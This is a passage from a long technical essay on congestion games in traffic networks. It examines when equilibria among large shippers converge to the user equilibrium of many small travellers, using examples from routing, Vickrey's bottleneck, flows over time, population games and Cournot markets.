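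Cominetti and colleagues show that the user equilibria for t̃ correspond exactly to the equilibria of a Poisson game on the network. They also show that such games are limits of ordinary games with many players who are each unlikely to take part. The economist Roger Myerson introduced Poisson games in 1998 and derived them from axioms, mainly to analyse large elections, in which nobody knows how many others will vote.

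Some realistic cases fall outside both theorems. Cominetti and colleagues leave open the case where vehicles differ both in size and in how often they are present, as lorries and cars may. They also leave open the case where a navigation service or a parcel company controls a fixed share of the traffic while everyone else drives alone. Here they conjecture that, as the individual loads shrink, the limit is the equilibrium described earlier for one large shipper among many small ones.

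### From 5/2 to 4/3

Computer scientists measure the inefficiency of equilibria by the price of anarchy, the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. Roughgarden and Tardos proved in 2002 that it is at most 4/3 for user equilibrium with straight-line link costs. In 2005, two groups of researchers independently proved that it can reach 5/2 for equal indivisible loads with such costs.

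Three travellers are enough to reach 5/2. Suppose each owns two links, G and H, and the travel time on every link equals the number of travellers using it. A traveller can take the short route, over their own G and H, or a long route, over the other two travellers' G links and one of their H links. Each H link is on only one long route.

If everyone takes the short route, each traveller's cost is 2. If everyone takes the long route, each G link has two users and each H link has one, so each traveller's cost is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. A traveller who switched to the short route would be the third user of their own G link and the second user of their own H link, so their cost would still be 5. Nobody gains by switching, so the long routes form an equilibrium with 5/2 times the lowest cost.

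This equilibrium depends on an exact tie and disappears as soon as the loads get smaller. If two loads of size ½ replace each traveller, switching to the short route gives a load a total of 2.5 + 1.5 = 4 instead of 5. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) finds ties of this kind in a broader class of worst-case games, where players are indifferent between their equilibrium actions and the ones they take at the optimum.

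A short calculation shows how the general bound depends on the size of the loads. Let Y be the link flows at an equilibrium without random choices, X the flows at the optimum and w the size of every load. No load can gain by switching to the route it has at the optimum, where it would raise the flow by at most w. Adding over all loads gives

Σ Y t(Y) ≤ Σ X t(Y + w), summed over links.

As w goes to zero, the right-hand side approaches Σ X t(Y). For a cost t(X) = aX + b, the inequality (X − Y/2)² ≥ 0 implies that

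X t(Y) ≤ X t(X) + ¼ Y t(Y).

The equilibrium cost is therefore at most 4/3 of the optimal cost. With w = 1 and whole numbers of travellers, the corresponding inequality is X(Y + 1) ≤ (5/3)X² + (1/3)Y², and the bound becomes (5/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 5/2. The difference comes entirely from the extra unit that a traveller adds to a link by joining it.

Feldman, Immorlica and colleagues (2015), in *The Price of Anarchy in Large Games*, used this approach for sequences in which n players each carry a load of 1/n. They showed that the worst-case ratio approaches the one for user equilibrium and that, if the slopes of the link costs are bounded, any excess over that limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Their proof does not address whether the flows converge, so it covers a wide range of equilibrium concepts but only bounds inefficiency from above.

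The convergence theorem of Cominetti and colleagues shows that, for any particular sequence of networks, the total costs of both the worst and the best equilibrium approach the cost at user equilibrium, and the optimal cost converges as well. On the Wheatstone network, the best equilibrium is optimal with two loads, but it costs 1.27 times the optimum with ten loads and 4/3 times the optimum in the limit. Smaller loads therefore do not always improve the outcome. Although they remove the very bad equilibria, on this network they also remove the optimal one.

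Total cost also converges when full-size loads are seldom present, but to its value at the altered user equilibrium, so the limiting inefficiency can differ from that for tiny loads. On the Wheatstone network, the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost tends to 1 because travellers avoid the harmful shortcut. The ratio can also rise. Suppose a demand of 1 can use two roads, one whose cost equals its flow x and one whose cost is always 2. With tiny loads, everyone takes the first road, which is optimal. With random full-size loads, the first road has an altered cost of 1 + x. Everyone still takes it, but the optimum would send only half of them there, and the ratio is 8/7.

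In a related paper, Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2019), in *Price of Anarchy in Bernoulli Congestion Games with Affine Costs*, worked out the worst case for every probability p of being present. With straight-line costs it is

1 + p + p²/(1 + p)

for p above about 0.38. This is 5/2 for travellers who are certain to be present and 5/3 for those who are present half the time. For p of ¼ or less, the worst case is exactly 4/3, whatever the network and the number of travellers. The bound for user equilibrium therefore already applies to travellers who are on the road one day in four, long before their chance of being present is close to zero.

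All of these results assume roughly fixed total traffic. Wu, Möhring and colleagues (2020), in *A convergence analysis of the price of anarchy in atomic congestion games*, instead let the total demand T grow on a fixed network with indivisible loads. If every link cost is a polynomial of the same degree and the largest load becomes negligible relative to T, the price of anarchy tends to 1, so even the worst equilibrium becomes nearly optimal.

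The reason is that heavy traffic makes the constants in the link costs negligible. Each cost is then approximately aX^p, whose marginal cost is p + 1 times the cost itself, so a flow that equalises costs also equalises marginal costs. For example, if one road costs X and another X + 1, the user equilibrium costs 14 per cent more than the optimum when the demand is 1, but only 0.2 per cent more when it is 10.

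## Shippers who also choose when to depart

In the models so far, a truck that joins a link slows all the other traffic on it. In a queue at a bridge, a truck delays only the vehicles behind it, so how much a shipper slows itself depends on the order in which its trucks depart.

A driver's cost can also jump with a small change in arrival time. Suppose a bridge lets 1,500 vehicles an hour across and a shipper releases 300 trucks at 8:00. A driver who arrives a second before the trucks crosses at once, while one who arrives a second after them waits 12 minutes. Rosen's existence theorem does not apply when costs jump, and a game between two competing fleets can have no equilibrium.

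### Vickrey's bottleneck

William Vickrey published the standard model of departure-time choice in 1969. In the version presented in *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), travellers use a single link and choose only when to depart. Each bears the cost of queueing plus the cost of arriving earlier or later than they would like.

Suppose the bridge can carry 1,500 vehicles an hour, and 3,000 commuters all want to cross at 9:00. An hour in the queue costs a commuter $10, crossing an hour early costs $5, and crossing an hour late costs $20. The crossing takes no time apart from the queue.

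At user equilibrium, every commuter has the same cost. The traffic takes two hours to cross the bridge. Neither the first nor the last commuter queues, so the first one's cost of being early must equal the last one's cost of being late. The first therefore crosses 1.6 hours early, at 7:24, and the last crosses 0.4 hours late, at 9:24, each at a cost of $8. The commuter who crosses at exactly 9:00 has only a queueing cost, which must also be $8, so the wait is 48 minutes.

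Commuters produce this queue by departing at 3,000 an hour from 7:24 to 8:12 and at 500 an hour from then until 9:24. Their total cost is $24,000, half of it from queueing. A single shipper with all 3,000 vehicles would release them at 1,500 an hour over the same two hours. The vehicles would cross at the same times without queueing, and the total cost would be $12,000.

### Two fleets and no equilibrium

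Suppose two shippers with 1,500 vehicles each simultaneously choose departure schedules for their whole fleets. Silva, Lindsey and colleagues (2017) studied games of this kind in *On the Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium in the Bottleneck Model*. A pure Nash equilibrium, in which neither shipper picks its schedule at random, may not exist.

To see why, suppose shipper A holds back one queueing vehicle by a minute. A's other vehicles that move ahead of it only swap places with it, and since they are interchangeable this costs A nothing. What matters is how many of B's vehicles get ahead. If B is sending r vehicles an hour, the change makes A's fleet depart one vehicle-minute later in total but arrive only r/1,500 vehicle-minutes later. For vehicles that will be late, the saving in queueing equals the extra lateness when

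10(1 − r/1,500) = 20r/1,500,

which gives r = 500. For vehicles that will be early, arriving later is an advantage, and the same calculation gives r = 3,000.

For both shippers to keep sending vehicles into the queue, each must therefore send 3,000 an hour while arrivals are early and 500 an hour once they are late. Only one schedule is consistent with these rates. From 7:24 to 8:44, the two fleets together use the bridge at exactly its capacity, without a queue. Between 8:44 and 8:48 they send 400 vehicles, which creates a 12-minute wait, and then they send 1,000 an hour until the queue disappears at 9:24.

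A shipper cannot gain from a small change to this pattern but can gain from a large one. Verhoef and Silva (2015), in *Dynamic Equilibrium at a Congestible Facility Under Market Power*, describe the deviation in words. The shipper withdraws part of its fleet from the queue, so the rival's vehicles clear the bottleneck sooner, and the shipper then uses the freed time without queueing.

In the example, A holds back the 500 vehicles it would have sent after 8:44. B's vehicles alone create a queue of only 100, which clears by 8:54. A then sends its 500 at 1,000 an hour, alongside B's 500 an hour, and finishes at 9:24 as before. Its cost for these vehicles falls from $1,833 to $1,625. The new pattern is not an equilibrium either. Because A sends nothing between 8:44 and 8:54, B could release its vehicles at the bridge's capacity, and they would cross at the same times without queueing.

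### When two fleets do reach an equilibrium

According to Verhoef and Silva, the result that no equilibrium exists with two shippers applies when an hour of lateness costs more than an hour of queueing. Otherwise there are equilibria, but they have no queue.

The boundary follows from the calculation above. With a queueing cost of $10, the two shippers' late departures total 30,000/(10 + γ) vehicles an hour, where γ is the cost of an hour's lateness. If γ is $10 or less, this rate is at least the bridge's capacity, so a queue could never drain.

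Identical shippers may then have quite different costs. Suppose earliness and lateness both cost $5 an hour, so that the fleets cross between 8:00 and 10:00. A sends 500 vehicles an hour in the first and last half-hours and 1,000 an hour in between. B fills the rest of the capacity, sending 1,000 an hour in the first and last half-hours and 500 an hour in between. Each sends 1,500 vehicles, and neither can gain by changing its schedule. A's total cost is $3,125 and B's is $4,375, because A has most of the convenient crossing times. Swapping A and B gives another equilibrium, and many patterns between the two are also equilibria.

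The total in this example is as low as it can be, but queue-free equilibria may also start too early or too late. This happens, for example, when the lateness cost is again $20, A's vehicles want to cross at 9:00, and B's want to cross at 9:54. A uses the bridge during its ideal hour, from 8:12 to 9:12. B would like to start at 9:06 but cannot start until 9:12. Starting A's fleet three minutes earlier would cost A less than it saved B, but A has no reason to do it.

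Even so, the 2017 paper concludes that shippers who take their self-imposed delays into account can achieve much, and possibly all, of the saving that central control or time-varying tolls would bring.

### What happens to the limit

A theorem that every limit of Nash equilibria is a user equilibrium tells us nothing about a sequence of games that have no equilibria.

Adding shippers does not obviously solve the problem. With n shippers, each shipper's rivals must together send 3,000 or 500 vehicles an hour into the queue, so the total departure rates are n/(n − 1) times the commuters'. In the first example, the pattern that satisfies these conditions has a queue from 8:44 with two equal shippers, from 7:46 with ten and from 7:26 with a hundred, approaching the commuters' pattern, where the queue starts at 7:24. But these patterns are not equilibria, because a shipper can still reduce its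 costs by withdrawing vehicles from the queue. Doing so saves 17 per cent of the cost of the withdrawn vehicles with ten shippers and 2 per cent with a hundred.

The queue-free equilibria also disappear as the number of shippers grows. If a shipper's rivals cross at a high enough rate during the late period, the shipper gains by sending its vehicles earlier, ahead of theirs. Applying this to all n shippers shows that a queue-free equilibrium requires γ to be at most 1/(n − 1) of the queueing cost. With γ at $5 and the queueing cost at $10, that allows three shippers but not four. So the queue-free two-shipper equilibrium in that example is a poor guide to what many shippers would do.

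The weaker claim, that user equilibrium is an approximate Nash equilibrium, does hold. Suppose n equal shippers follow the commuters' pattern in the first example. Removing one shipper's fleet shortens the wait by at most 2/n hours, and each hour cut from the wait saves at most $30 per vehicle in queueing and lateness. No shipper can therefore gain more than $60/n per vehicle, and this bound goes to zero as n grows. The convergence theorems for mean field games have a similar form.

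The approximation improves at the same rate as on the two-road network A, but it needs about fifteen times as many shippers to be equally accurate. With ten shippers, one that waits for the queue to clear and then sends its fleet across pays $5.14 per vehicle instead of $8, a saving of 36 per cent. With a hundred shippers, the same deviation saves 3.7 per cent. Both savings are roughly fifteen times those on network A.

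*Stability analysis of a departure time choice problem with atomic vehicle models* (2024) also uses approximate equilibrium, in a model where each vehicle chooses its own departure time. The approximation guarantees a pure equilibrium that corresponds to the one in the continuous model.

Travellers also might not reach the equilibrium. *Departure Time Choice with Parametric Heterogeneity* (2026) studies day-to-day learning by travellers with different costs, and reports that the literature has repeatedly found departure-time equilibria to be unstable, in contrast to classical results on learning in games. One learning rule, in which travellers consider only adjacent time slots, did converge in numerical experiments. These results concern travellers who each have a negligible effect on congestion, so user equilibrium may predict departure times poorly even without large shippers.

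### Changing the queue or the fleets

The non-existence of a pure equilibrium depends on details of the model. *Equilibrium in a dynamic model of congestion with large and small users* (Silva, Lindsey and de Palma, 2019) shows that a large shipper may send vehicles into a queue at a pure equilibrium if its vehicles' preferred arrival times are diverse enough. The 2017 result for equal shippers relies on every vehicle in a fleet wanting to arrive at the same time. That is a strong assumption for a parcel company, and probably for an airline too.

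Verhoef and Silva keep the same preferences but model congestion differently. In their model, a vehicle's delay depends only on how many others arrive at the same moment, not on a queue left by earlier vehicles. They argue that this may describe an airport better because travellers may have only a rough expectation of the delay at each time, and because an airport may open remote terminals or poorer runways when it is busy. They find a stable and unique equilibrium between two firms even when lateness costs more than delay. In their numerical examples, the two firms achieve at least 85 per cent of the saving that optimal tolls would bring.

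An equilibrium exists again because each arrival time now works like a separate road in a parallel network, with the penalty for being early or late as its fixed charge. Convergence then follows as it does on parallel roads. If delay is proportional to the arrival rate, n equal shippers spread a given number of vehicles over a peak √(1 + 1/n) times as long as the commuters'. The peak is 22 per cent longer with two shippers, 5 per cent with ten and 0.5 per cent with a hundred.

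Many facilities serve vehicles in order of arrival, so the queue is still a reasonable model for them. There, I would trust the approximate result more than the exact one, because a firm is unlikely to rebuild its whole schedule for a small gain.

### Routes through a network of queues

Networks of such queues have a continuous model and a discrete one. In the continuous model, called a flow over time, traffic is a fluid. Every link has a transit time and a capacity, and when fluid enters faster than the capacity, the excess waits in a queue at the entrance. Traffic enters the network at a constant rate, and at equilibrium every particle of fluid reaches the destination as early as it can, given the queues it will meet. Researchers call this equilibrium a Nash flow over time, but it is a user equilibrium because each particle is negligible.

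Without tolls, a particle at equilibrium is affected only by traffic that entered before it (*Nash Flows Over Time with Tolls*, 2025), so the equilibrium can be worked out forwards in time.

*Convergence of Approximate and Packet Routing Equilibria to Nash Flows Over Time* (Olver, Sering and Vargas Koch, 2024) gives an example with four parallel roads that have transit times of 3, 5, 7 and 9 minutes. Each road can carry 1 unit of traffic a minute, and 3 units a minute enter. At first all traffic takes road 1, where the wait grows by 2 minutes every minute. After one minute, road 2 is equally fast, and traffic splits evenly between the two. Five minutes from the start, the waits on roads 1 and 2 are 4 and 2 minutes, so road 3 is equally fast too. Each of the three roads then carries 1 unit a minute, the queues stop growing, and road 4 is never used.

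In the discrete model, traffic consists of packets that each take a single route. Suppose three packets of size 1 enter one after another at the start of every minute, and each takes the fastest road, with ties going to the road with the shorter transit time. The table compares the queues just before each new group enters.

| Minute | Road 1, fluid | Road 1, packets | Road 2, fluid | Road 2, packets |
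|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 5 and later | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The queues never differ by more than half a packet, so halving both the packets and the interval between groups halves the error.

### Convergence with fixed routes

On a general network, a small error on one link changes when traffic reaches the next, which may lead packets to choose different routes. *Convergence of a Packet Routing Model to Flows Over Time* (Sering, Vargas Koch and Ziemke, 2021) deals with the timing errors while holding routes fixed. Its packet model formalises the part of MATSim, a widely used traffic simulator, that moves vehicles through the network. Time advances in steps, packets from different links merge like a zip, and a link that could release 2.5 packets per step carries the unused half over to the next step.

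As the time step and the packet size both go to zero, the packets' movements converge to the flow over time with the same routes, for any number of origin-destination pairs. The proof assigns fluid particles to packets and bounds the difference in their arrival times link by link. Since every link takes some minimum time to cross, the bounds for later times can be derived from those for earlier ones.

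The theorem also gives approximate equilibria of the packet game. With several origin-destination pairs, that game may have no exact pure equilibrium, but the continuous model always has an equilibrium. Packets that follow the routes of the continuous equilibrium have nearly the same travel times as the fluid, so none can gain much by switching. This does not show that every equilibrium of the packet game is close to the continuous one.

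### Convergence of the equilibria

Olver and colleagues proved this stronger statement for networks with one origin, one destination and a constant inflow, in work they first presented in 2023. As the packet size goes to zero, the queues and the earliest possible arrival times at every node converge to those of the continuous equilibrium. The error stays small however long traffic keeps entering.

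The result follows from a theorem about approximate equilibria of the continuous model. If every particle leaves each node on its route at most δ later than the earliest time it could have reached that node, the arrival times converge to those of the exact equilibrium as δ goes to zero.

The condition has to hold at every node because a particle can be late along the way and still catch up. For example, if a wide final link has a long queue, particles that join it several minutes apart may leave it almost together. Olver and colleagues show that if all particles reach the destination within ε of their best time, their delays at the other nodes are at most ε times a constant that depends on the network.

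To apply this to packets, they treat each packet as a cluster of particles that travel together. The particles at the front wait at each node until the rest of the packet has crossed the link. This delays them slightly, in proportion to the packet size, so an equilibrium among packets is an approximate equilibrium of the fluid.

The hard part is showing that small errors do not add up over time. An exact equilibrium consists of phases, like those on the four roads, in which every arrival time changes at a constant rate. A new phase begins when a route comes into use or a queue disappears, and the last phase starts after a finite time and continues forever. For times before the last phase, the proof sets aside any link that is far from changing status and applies the theorem to the simpler network that remains.

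In the last phase, the errors must correct themselves. On the four roads, if the queue on road 1 made that road more than δ slower than road 2, nobody would join the queue and it would shrink. On a general network, Olver and colleagues compare the traffic entering and leaving a group of nodes, and show that a large drift in arrival times would violate conservation of flow.

The result also lets theorems about the continuous model carry over to packets. In that model, queues stay bounded if the inflow does not exceed the capacity of the minimum cut between origin and destination, and the same holds for packets that are small enough. Work on the last phase, such as *Optimizing the Steady-State Travel Time of Nash Flows over Time* (2026), which considers increases in link capacity, also becomes more relevant to networks of real vehicles.

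The theorem gives no usable formula for the error at a given packet size. It also does not cover networks with several origin-destination pairs, for which *Nash Flows Over Time with Tolls* describes the characterisation of equilibria as "still wide open". Tolls are a further complication because equilibria with tolls lack some properties of toll-free equilibria.

### Fleets that route over time

Each of these packets acts in its own interest, whereas *Atomic Splittable Flow Over Time Games* (Adamik and Sering, 2020) studies a finite number of large players, such as navigation companies and freight firms, that route their traffic through the same kind of queues. Each player wants as much of its traffic as possible to arrive before a deadline. If players can base their routing only on the time, there may be no Nash equilibrium, even on two parallel roads. If they can also see the current congestion,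 equilibria exist on any set of parallel roads, and every equilibrium maximizes the total traffic that arrives in time.

As the number of players grows, this total does not approach the total in a Nash flow over time. On the four roads with a deadline of 20 minutes, the players together deliver 45 units, because they use roads 1, 2 and 3 from the start. In the Nash flow over time, road 2 stays empty for the first minute and road 3 for the first five, and only 39 units arrive. The totals differ because a shipper with a deadline does not mind whether a truck arrives after 5 minutes or 15, while every particle in a Nash flow over time takes the route that gets it there soonest. The game between shippers with deadlines should therefore be compared with a game in which negligible travellers also care only about the deadline.

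## The same limit in other games with many players

Haurie and Marcotte compared a network shared by many shippers with one shared by a continuum of travellers. Game theorists have made the same comparison for elections, markets and other games in which each player is a tiny part of the population. Their results show which parts of the network theorem depend on congestion, and how convergence can fail when players benefit when others make the same choice or when one small trader can move a price.

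### Nonatomic games

Schmeidler (1973), in *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games*, studied games whose players are the points of an interval, so each has zero weight. Each player picks one of finitely many actions, and their payoff depends on that action and on what the population as a whole does. At an equilibrium, all players except a set of total length zero have chosen a best action. Schmeidler's examples include voters and drivers who can choose among several roads.

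A road network becomes such a game if each point of the interval is a traveller with an origin and a destination, and the actions are the routes. The flow on a link is the total length of the set of travellers whose routes use it, and a traveller's payoff is minus the cost of their route. In a Nash equilibrium, if a route carries a positive share of an origin-destination pair's travellers, some of them are choosing a best action, so no other route for that pair has a lower cost, which is the condition for user equilibrium. Conversely, if a flow is a user equilibrium, one can assign each pair's travellers to routes in the same proportions as the flow, and no traveller will want to switch. Milchtaich (2005), in *Topological Conditions for Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Networks*, makes the same identification for identical travellers.

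Schmeidler's main result is that an equilibrium without random choices exists if payoffs depend only on the share of players who choose each action. Link costs depend only on these shares, so a user equilibrium exists whenever the costs are continuous. Schmeidler's result also covers travellers who bear different costs on the same link, which the proof that minimises Beckmann's integral does not.

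Members of a crowd do not need to randomise, because different members can take different actions. For example, travellers can split evenly between two roads if half of them take each. Schmeidler used this idea to recover Nash's theorem. He replaced each of n players with an interval of players of length 1/n, all with the original player's payoffs. In an equilibrium where nobody randomises, the fraction of an interval that takes an action is the probability with which the original player takes it.

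### What it means for a limit game to be right

A claim that the continuum describes large finite games can mean at least three things:

- If the equilibria of the finite games approach some state as the number of players grows, that state is an equilibrium of the continuum.
- If a large finite number of players follow an equilibrium of the continuum, none of them can gain much by deviating.
- Every equilibrium of the continuum is the limit of exact equilibria of the finite games.

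Under Haurie and Marcotte's theorem, Nash equilibria converge to the user equilibrium as the number of shippers grows. On network A, the user equilibrium is also nearly stable in the finite game, because a shipper gains only 1/(4N²) by leaving it. Both results rest on continuity. One small player changes the payoffs only slightly, so a choice that is best in the finite game is nearly best in the continuum, and vice versa.

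Proving that every equilibrium of the continuum is a limit of exact equilibria of the finite games requires further assumptions. The claim can fail on Vickrey's bottleneck, where competing fleets may have no exact equilibrium without random choices. If the finite games have equilibria and the continuum has only one, the claim follows from the result that limits of finite-game equilibria are equilibria of the continuum, as in the proof for a general network. Strictly increasing link costs make the link flows unique, but not the routes of individual travellers.

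*Infinite player noncooperative games and the continuity of the Nash equilibrium correspondence* (1988) shows that, for a broad class of games, limits of equilibria are equilibria and the converse nearly holds. The games must be equicontinuous, which means roughly that a small change in the crowd's behaviour has a small effect on every player's payoff, with the same bound for all players. Convergence can fail without a condition like this, as it did for the queues whose spare capacity shrank to 1/N, where shippers never came to behave like commuters.

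### Roads that get cheaper with use

Suppose two bus lines connect the same places, and the operator runs more buses on the busier one. A trip on a line costs 1 − X, where X is the share of travellers who use it. With a continuum of travellers, an even split is an equilibrium, because a trip on either line costs 0.5 and no single traveller can change that.

Now let N travellers, where N is even, divide evenly between the lines. A traveller who switches raises the other line's share to 1/2 + 1/N and pays 0.5 − 1/N instead of 0.5, so the even split is not an equilibrium. An uneven split with travellers on both lines is not an equilibrium either, because those on the less popular line gain by leaving it. The only equilibria without random choices have everyone on the same line, at a distance of 0.5 from the even split however large N is.

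The other two claims still hold. Switching from the even split saves a player only 1/N, so the even split is an approximate equilibrium, and the two states with everybody on one line are also equilibria of the continuum. The even split is also the limit when players choose at random. If everyone else tosses a coin, no player can do better than toss one too, and the share on each line approaches one half as N grows.

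An even split between the two lines is not a Nash equilibrium even when shippers can divide their loads. If N equal shippers each split their load evenly, each has a cost of 1/(2N). A shipper that moves its whole load to one line raises that line's share to 1/2 + 1/(2N) and lowers its own cost by 1/(2N²). The shipper's marginal costs on the two lines are equal at the even split, but its total cost is concave in its own flow, so the even split is its worst choice.

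In the finite game, a traveller's own weight affects travel times. If two congested roads have equal travel times, anyone who switches makes the other road slower and ends up worse off. Travellers who would be indifferent in the continuum therefore have a reason to stay, whereas on the bus lines they have a reason to move.

### Potentials and learning

Sandholm's *Potential Games with Continuous Player Sets* (2001) explains how the even split can be an equilibrium only with a continuum of players. A potential is a function of the shares of players choosing each action, and its slope with respect to a share equals the payoff of that action. Any profitable switch therefore raises the potential. For a road network, the potential is the negative of Beckmann's integral.

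On the bus lines, the potential is ½(x₁² + x₂²) minus a constant, where x₁ and x₂ are the shares of travellers on each line. The even split minimizes the potential. It is still an equilibrium of the continuum, because equilibria there are the states that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum, and a minimum can satisfy them too. In a finite game, each player's switch changes the shares by a positive amount, so a switch in either direction from the even split raises the potential and benefits the player who makes it.

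Sandholm restores the match by considering only equilibria that survive small disturbances. Suppose travellers drift towards actions with higher payoffs, in the weak sense that growth in an action's share is positively correlated with its payoff. Then the potential rises whenever behaviour changes. If behaviour also keeps changing while anyone could gain by switching, it always ends up at equilibria, and the stable ones are the local maxima of the potential. An even split between two bus lines is unstable, because once slightly more than half of the travellers take one line, the rest follow. On a network with strictly increasing costs, traffic converges to the single user equilibrium from any starting point.

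A game has a potential only if its costs are symmetric, meaning that one more traveller on route i changes the cost of route j by as much as one more traveller on route j changes the cost of route i. Road networks satisfy this condition because two routes affect each other only through the links they share. Departure times from a bottleneck violate it because a vehicle that leaves at 8:00 may delay those that leave at 8:30, but not the reverse. Sandholm's result therefore does not guarantee that commuters learn the equilibrium of Vickrey's model.

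Sandholm also shows that finite potential games approach these continuum games as the number of players, N, grows. If the players are identical, and the potential divided by N converges along with its slopes, then payoffs converge to the slopes of the limiting potential. For a road that costs X, Rosenthal's sum divided by N is X²/2 + X/(2N), while Beckmann's integral is X²/2. The difference, X/(2N), and its slope, 1/(2N), both go to zero as N grows.

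This theorem is about games and, as Cominetti and colleagues point out, does not address whether equilibria converge. The bus lines satisfy its conditions, but their equilibria with finitely many players never approach the even split. More recently, *Potential in population games* (2026) brings several earlier notions of potential under a single definition. Under this definition, the potential rises along every improvement curve, which is the population counterpart of a series of profitable moves by single players.

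One of Sandholm's efficiency results applies when every link costs aX^p, with the same power p but possibly different constants a. The potential is then proportional to the travellers' total payoff, so the user equilibrium is also the system optimum. If equal shippers share an origin and a destination on such a network, their marginal cost on each link is (1 + p/N) times the link's cost. This factor is the same on every link, so the Nash equilibrium flow equals the user equilibrium flow for every N. The two flows can differ when shippers have different routes, as the earlier example with loads of 2 and 3 shows.

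### Players with different tastes

Milchtaich (2000), in *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games*, studied games in which each player chooses one action, such as one of several parallel roads, and gets a lower payoff as more players choose the same action. The effect of crowding may differ between players as well as between actions, so one driver may mind a queue much more than another does. All players have the same weight.

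Finite games of this kind always have an equilibrium without random choices, and often many. For example, if there are as many players as actions and crowding lowers payoffs enough, any assignment of players to separate actions is an equilibrium. Milchtaich replaces each player by m copies with 1/m of the weight, and describes a state by the fraction of each original player's copies that choose each action. In the continuum, the total weight on every action and every player's payoff are the same at all equilibria. The equilibrium itself is generically unique, meaning that games with more than one are exceptional and almost any small change in payoffs removes the extra equilibria. When the continuum has a single equilibrium, all the equilibria of the finite games converge to it as m grows.

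A toll can remove the extra equilibria. Half of the travellers are locals and half are visitors. The cost of each of two roads is the share of travellers using it, and visitors pay an extra 0.1 on road 2. Without the toll, any mixture of locals and visitors on each road is an equilibrium as long as half of all travellers use each road. With the toll, the game with a continuum of travellers has only one equilibrium, in which all visitors take road 1 and all locals take road 2.

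With ten travellers, though, a visitor on road 2 has a cost of 0.6, and switching to road 1 would also cost 0.6, because the visitor's own weight adds 0.1 there. Every assignment with five travellers on each road is therefore still an equilibrium. With twelve travellers, a visitor's weight is only 0.083, so any visitor on road 2 would switch, and only the continuum's equilibrium remains. If the toll were 0.01, it would take just over a hundred travellers to eliminate the other equilibria.

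Milchtaich also bounds how much a change in the mix of players can change their overall behaviour. For example, replacing 3 per cent of the players with players of other types changes the total share choosing any action by at most 3 percentage points. This helps a planner who knows drivers' preferences only roughly, because being wrong about a small minority of drivers can cause only small errors in the predicted traffic on each road.

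These results do not carry over to routes that share links. In an example from Milchtaich's 2005 paper, three classes of travellers, with 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7 of the traffic, can each choose between a direct road and one route through a small grid. The largest class shares a link of the grid with each of the others. In one equilibrium, the largest class takes the direct road, the others use the grid, and everybody's cost is 2.57. In another, the largest class uses the grid, the others take the direct road, and everybody's cost is 3.43. All the mixtures in between are also equilibria.

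The worse equilibrium persists in finite games with indivisible loads, because any player who switched would join links that are already just as costly and add their own load to them. Adding players makes the continuum a better model here, but it doesn't help a planner predict which of the continuum's equilibria will occur.

### Markets with many traders

Economists had long argued that many small firms behave as if prices were given, and the earlier Cournot example supports this. In *The theory of the firm and industry equilibrium*, Osborne asks whether the argument still holds when each firm has a U-shaped average cost curve, and therefore an efficient scale of production.

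For instance, suppose that the price is 1 − Q and a firm that makes q units pays 0.01 + q². Its average cost is lowest at q = 0.1, where it equals 0.2, the competitive price. At most eleven Cournot firms can cover their costs. Each makes 0.071 units, and the price is 0.214. With a twelfth firm, all of them would lose money, so the number of firms cannot grow without limit while demand stays fixed. If demand is ten times as large at every price, up to 83 firms can cover their costs, and with 83 the price is 0.202.

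Firms therefore have to become small relative to the market. In *Perfectly Competitive Markets as the Limits of Cournot Markets*, Novshek (1983) starts from a market with a continuum of infinitesimal firms, whose costs can take almost any form and vary smoothly from firm to firm. He then takes a sequence of finite markets whose demand and mix of technologies approach those of the continuum. Far enough along the sequence, every market has a Cournot equilibrium, and all of these equilibria converge to the competitive one.

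Splitting a haulier into two half-sized ones adds a player without adding freight, but this works only because the routing model has no fixed costs. If each haulier needs a depot and enough freight to cover its cost, more hauliers require more freight, which means more congestion on a fixed network. Traffic can grow tenfold without changing travel times only if the roads grow too, whereas a market can grow tenfold and still clear at the same price.

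#### One small trader and a jump in the price

Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, measured how much one consumer can gain by misstating their demand to influence the price. The gain goes to zero if the economy grows by replication, or if a sequence of economies converges to one at which equilibrium prices vary continuously. Without such a condition, the gain need not shrink.

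For example, suppose N buyers each want one unit and will pay up to 2 for it, while N sellers together have N − 1/2 units and will accept any price of at least 1. Demand exceeds supply by half a unit, so buyers bid the price up to 2 and gain nothing. If one buyer instead asks for slightly less than half a unit, supply exceeds demand, the price falls to 1, and that buyer gains nearly 0.5, however large N is.

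As N grows, supply and demand per buyer approach equality, and in the limit every price from 1 to 2 clears the market. A negligible change in demand can then move the price from one end of this range to the other. If the market with ten buyers is replicated instead, two copies have a shortage of one unit, which a buyer could remove only by buying nothing. With three copies, no single buyer can remove the shortage.

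A shipper on a road network has no such influence, because link costs vary continuously with flow and a small load changes them only a little. Johansen (1977), in *Price-Taking Behavior*, compared this justification for price-taking with others and argued that they complement one another.

### Mean field games

Each player chooses once in the games so far, but in a mean field game each player's position changes over time, partly by choice and partly at random. If the random disturbances are independent, they average out across a continuum of players, so the distribution of players follows a predictable path even though no individual's path is predictable. Each player chooses the best plan given that path, and at equilibrium the plans together produce it.

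In a simple model of a morning commute, each driver leaves home early or late and then meets random delays on the way to a motorway. A driver who leaves early reaches it at 8:00 with probability 3/4 and at 8:30 otherwise. For a driver who leaves late, these probabilities are reversed. Each driver's penalty is the share of all drivers who enter the motorway at the same time, plus 0.2 for entering at 8:30.

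In the continuum, the two times must have equal costs, or every driver would leave early or every driver would leave late. The costs are equal when the shares are 0.6 at 8:00 and 0.4 at 8:30, which happens when 70 per cent of drivers leave early. The calculation runs backwards in time from the costs on the motorway to the choice at home, and forwards from those choices to the shares on the motorway. Mean field games in continuous time have one equation for each direction.

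With N drivers, there is an equilibrium in which each leaves early with probability 0.7 + 0.2/(N − 1). The table gives this probability and what happens if all N drivers instead use 0.7, the continuum probability. The saving is the most that one driver could gain by deviating if the others keep to 0.7.

| Drivers N | Equilibrium probability of leaving early | Standard deviation of the 8:00 share | Saving without seeing the others | Saving for a driver who sees the others and picks the better time |
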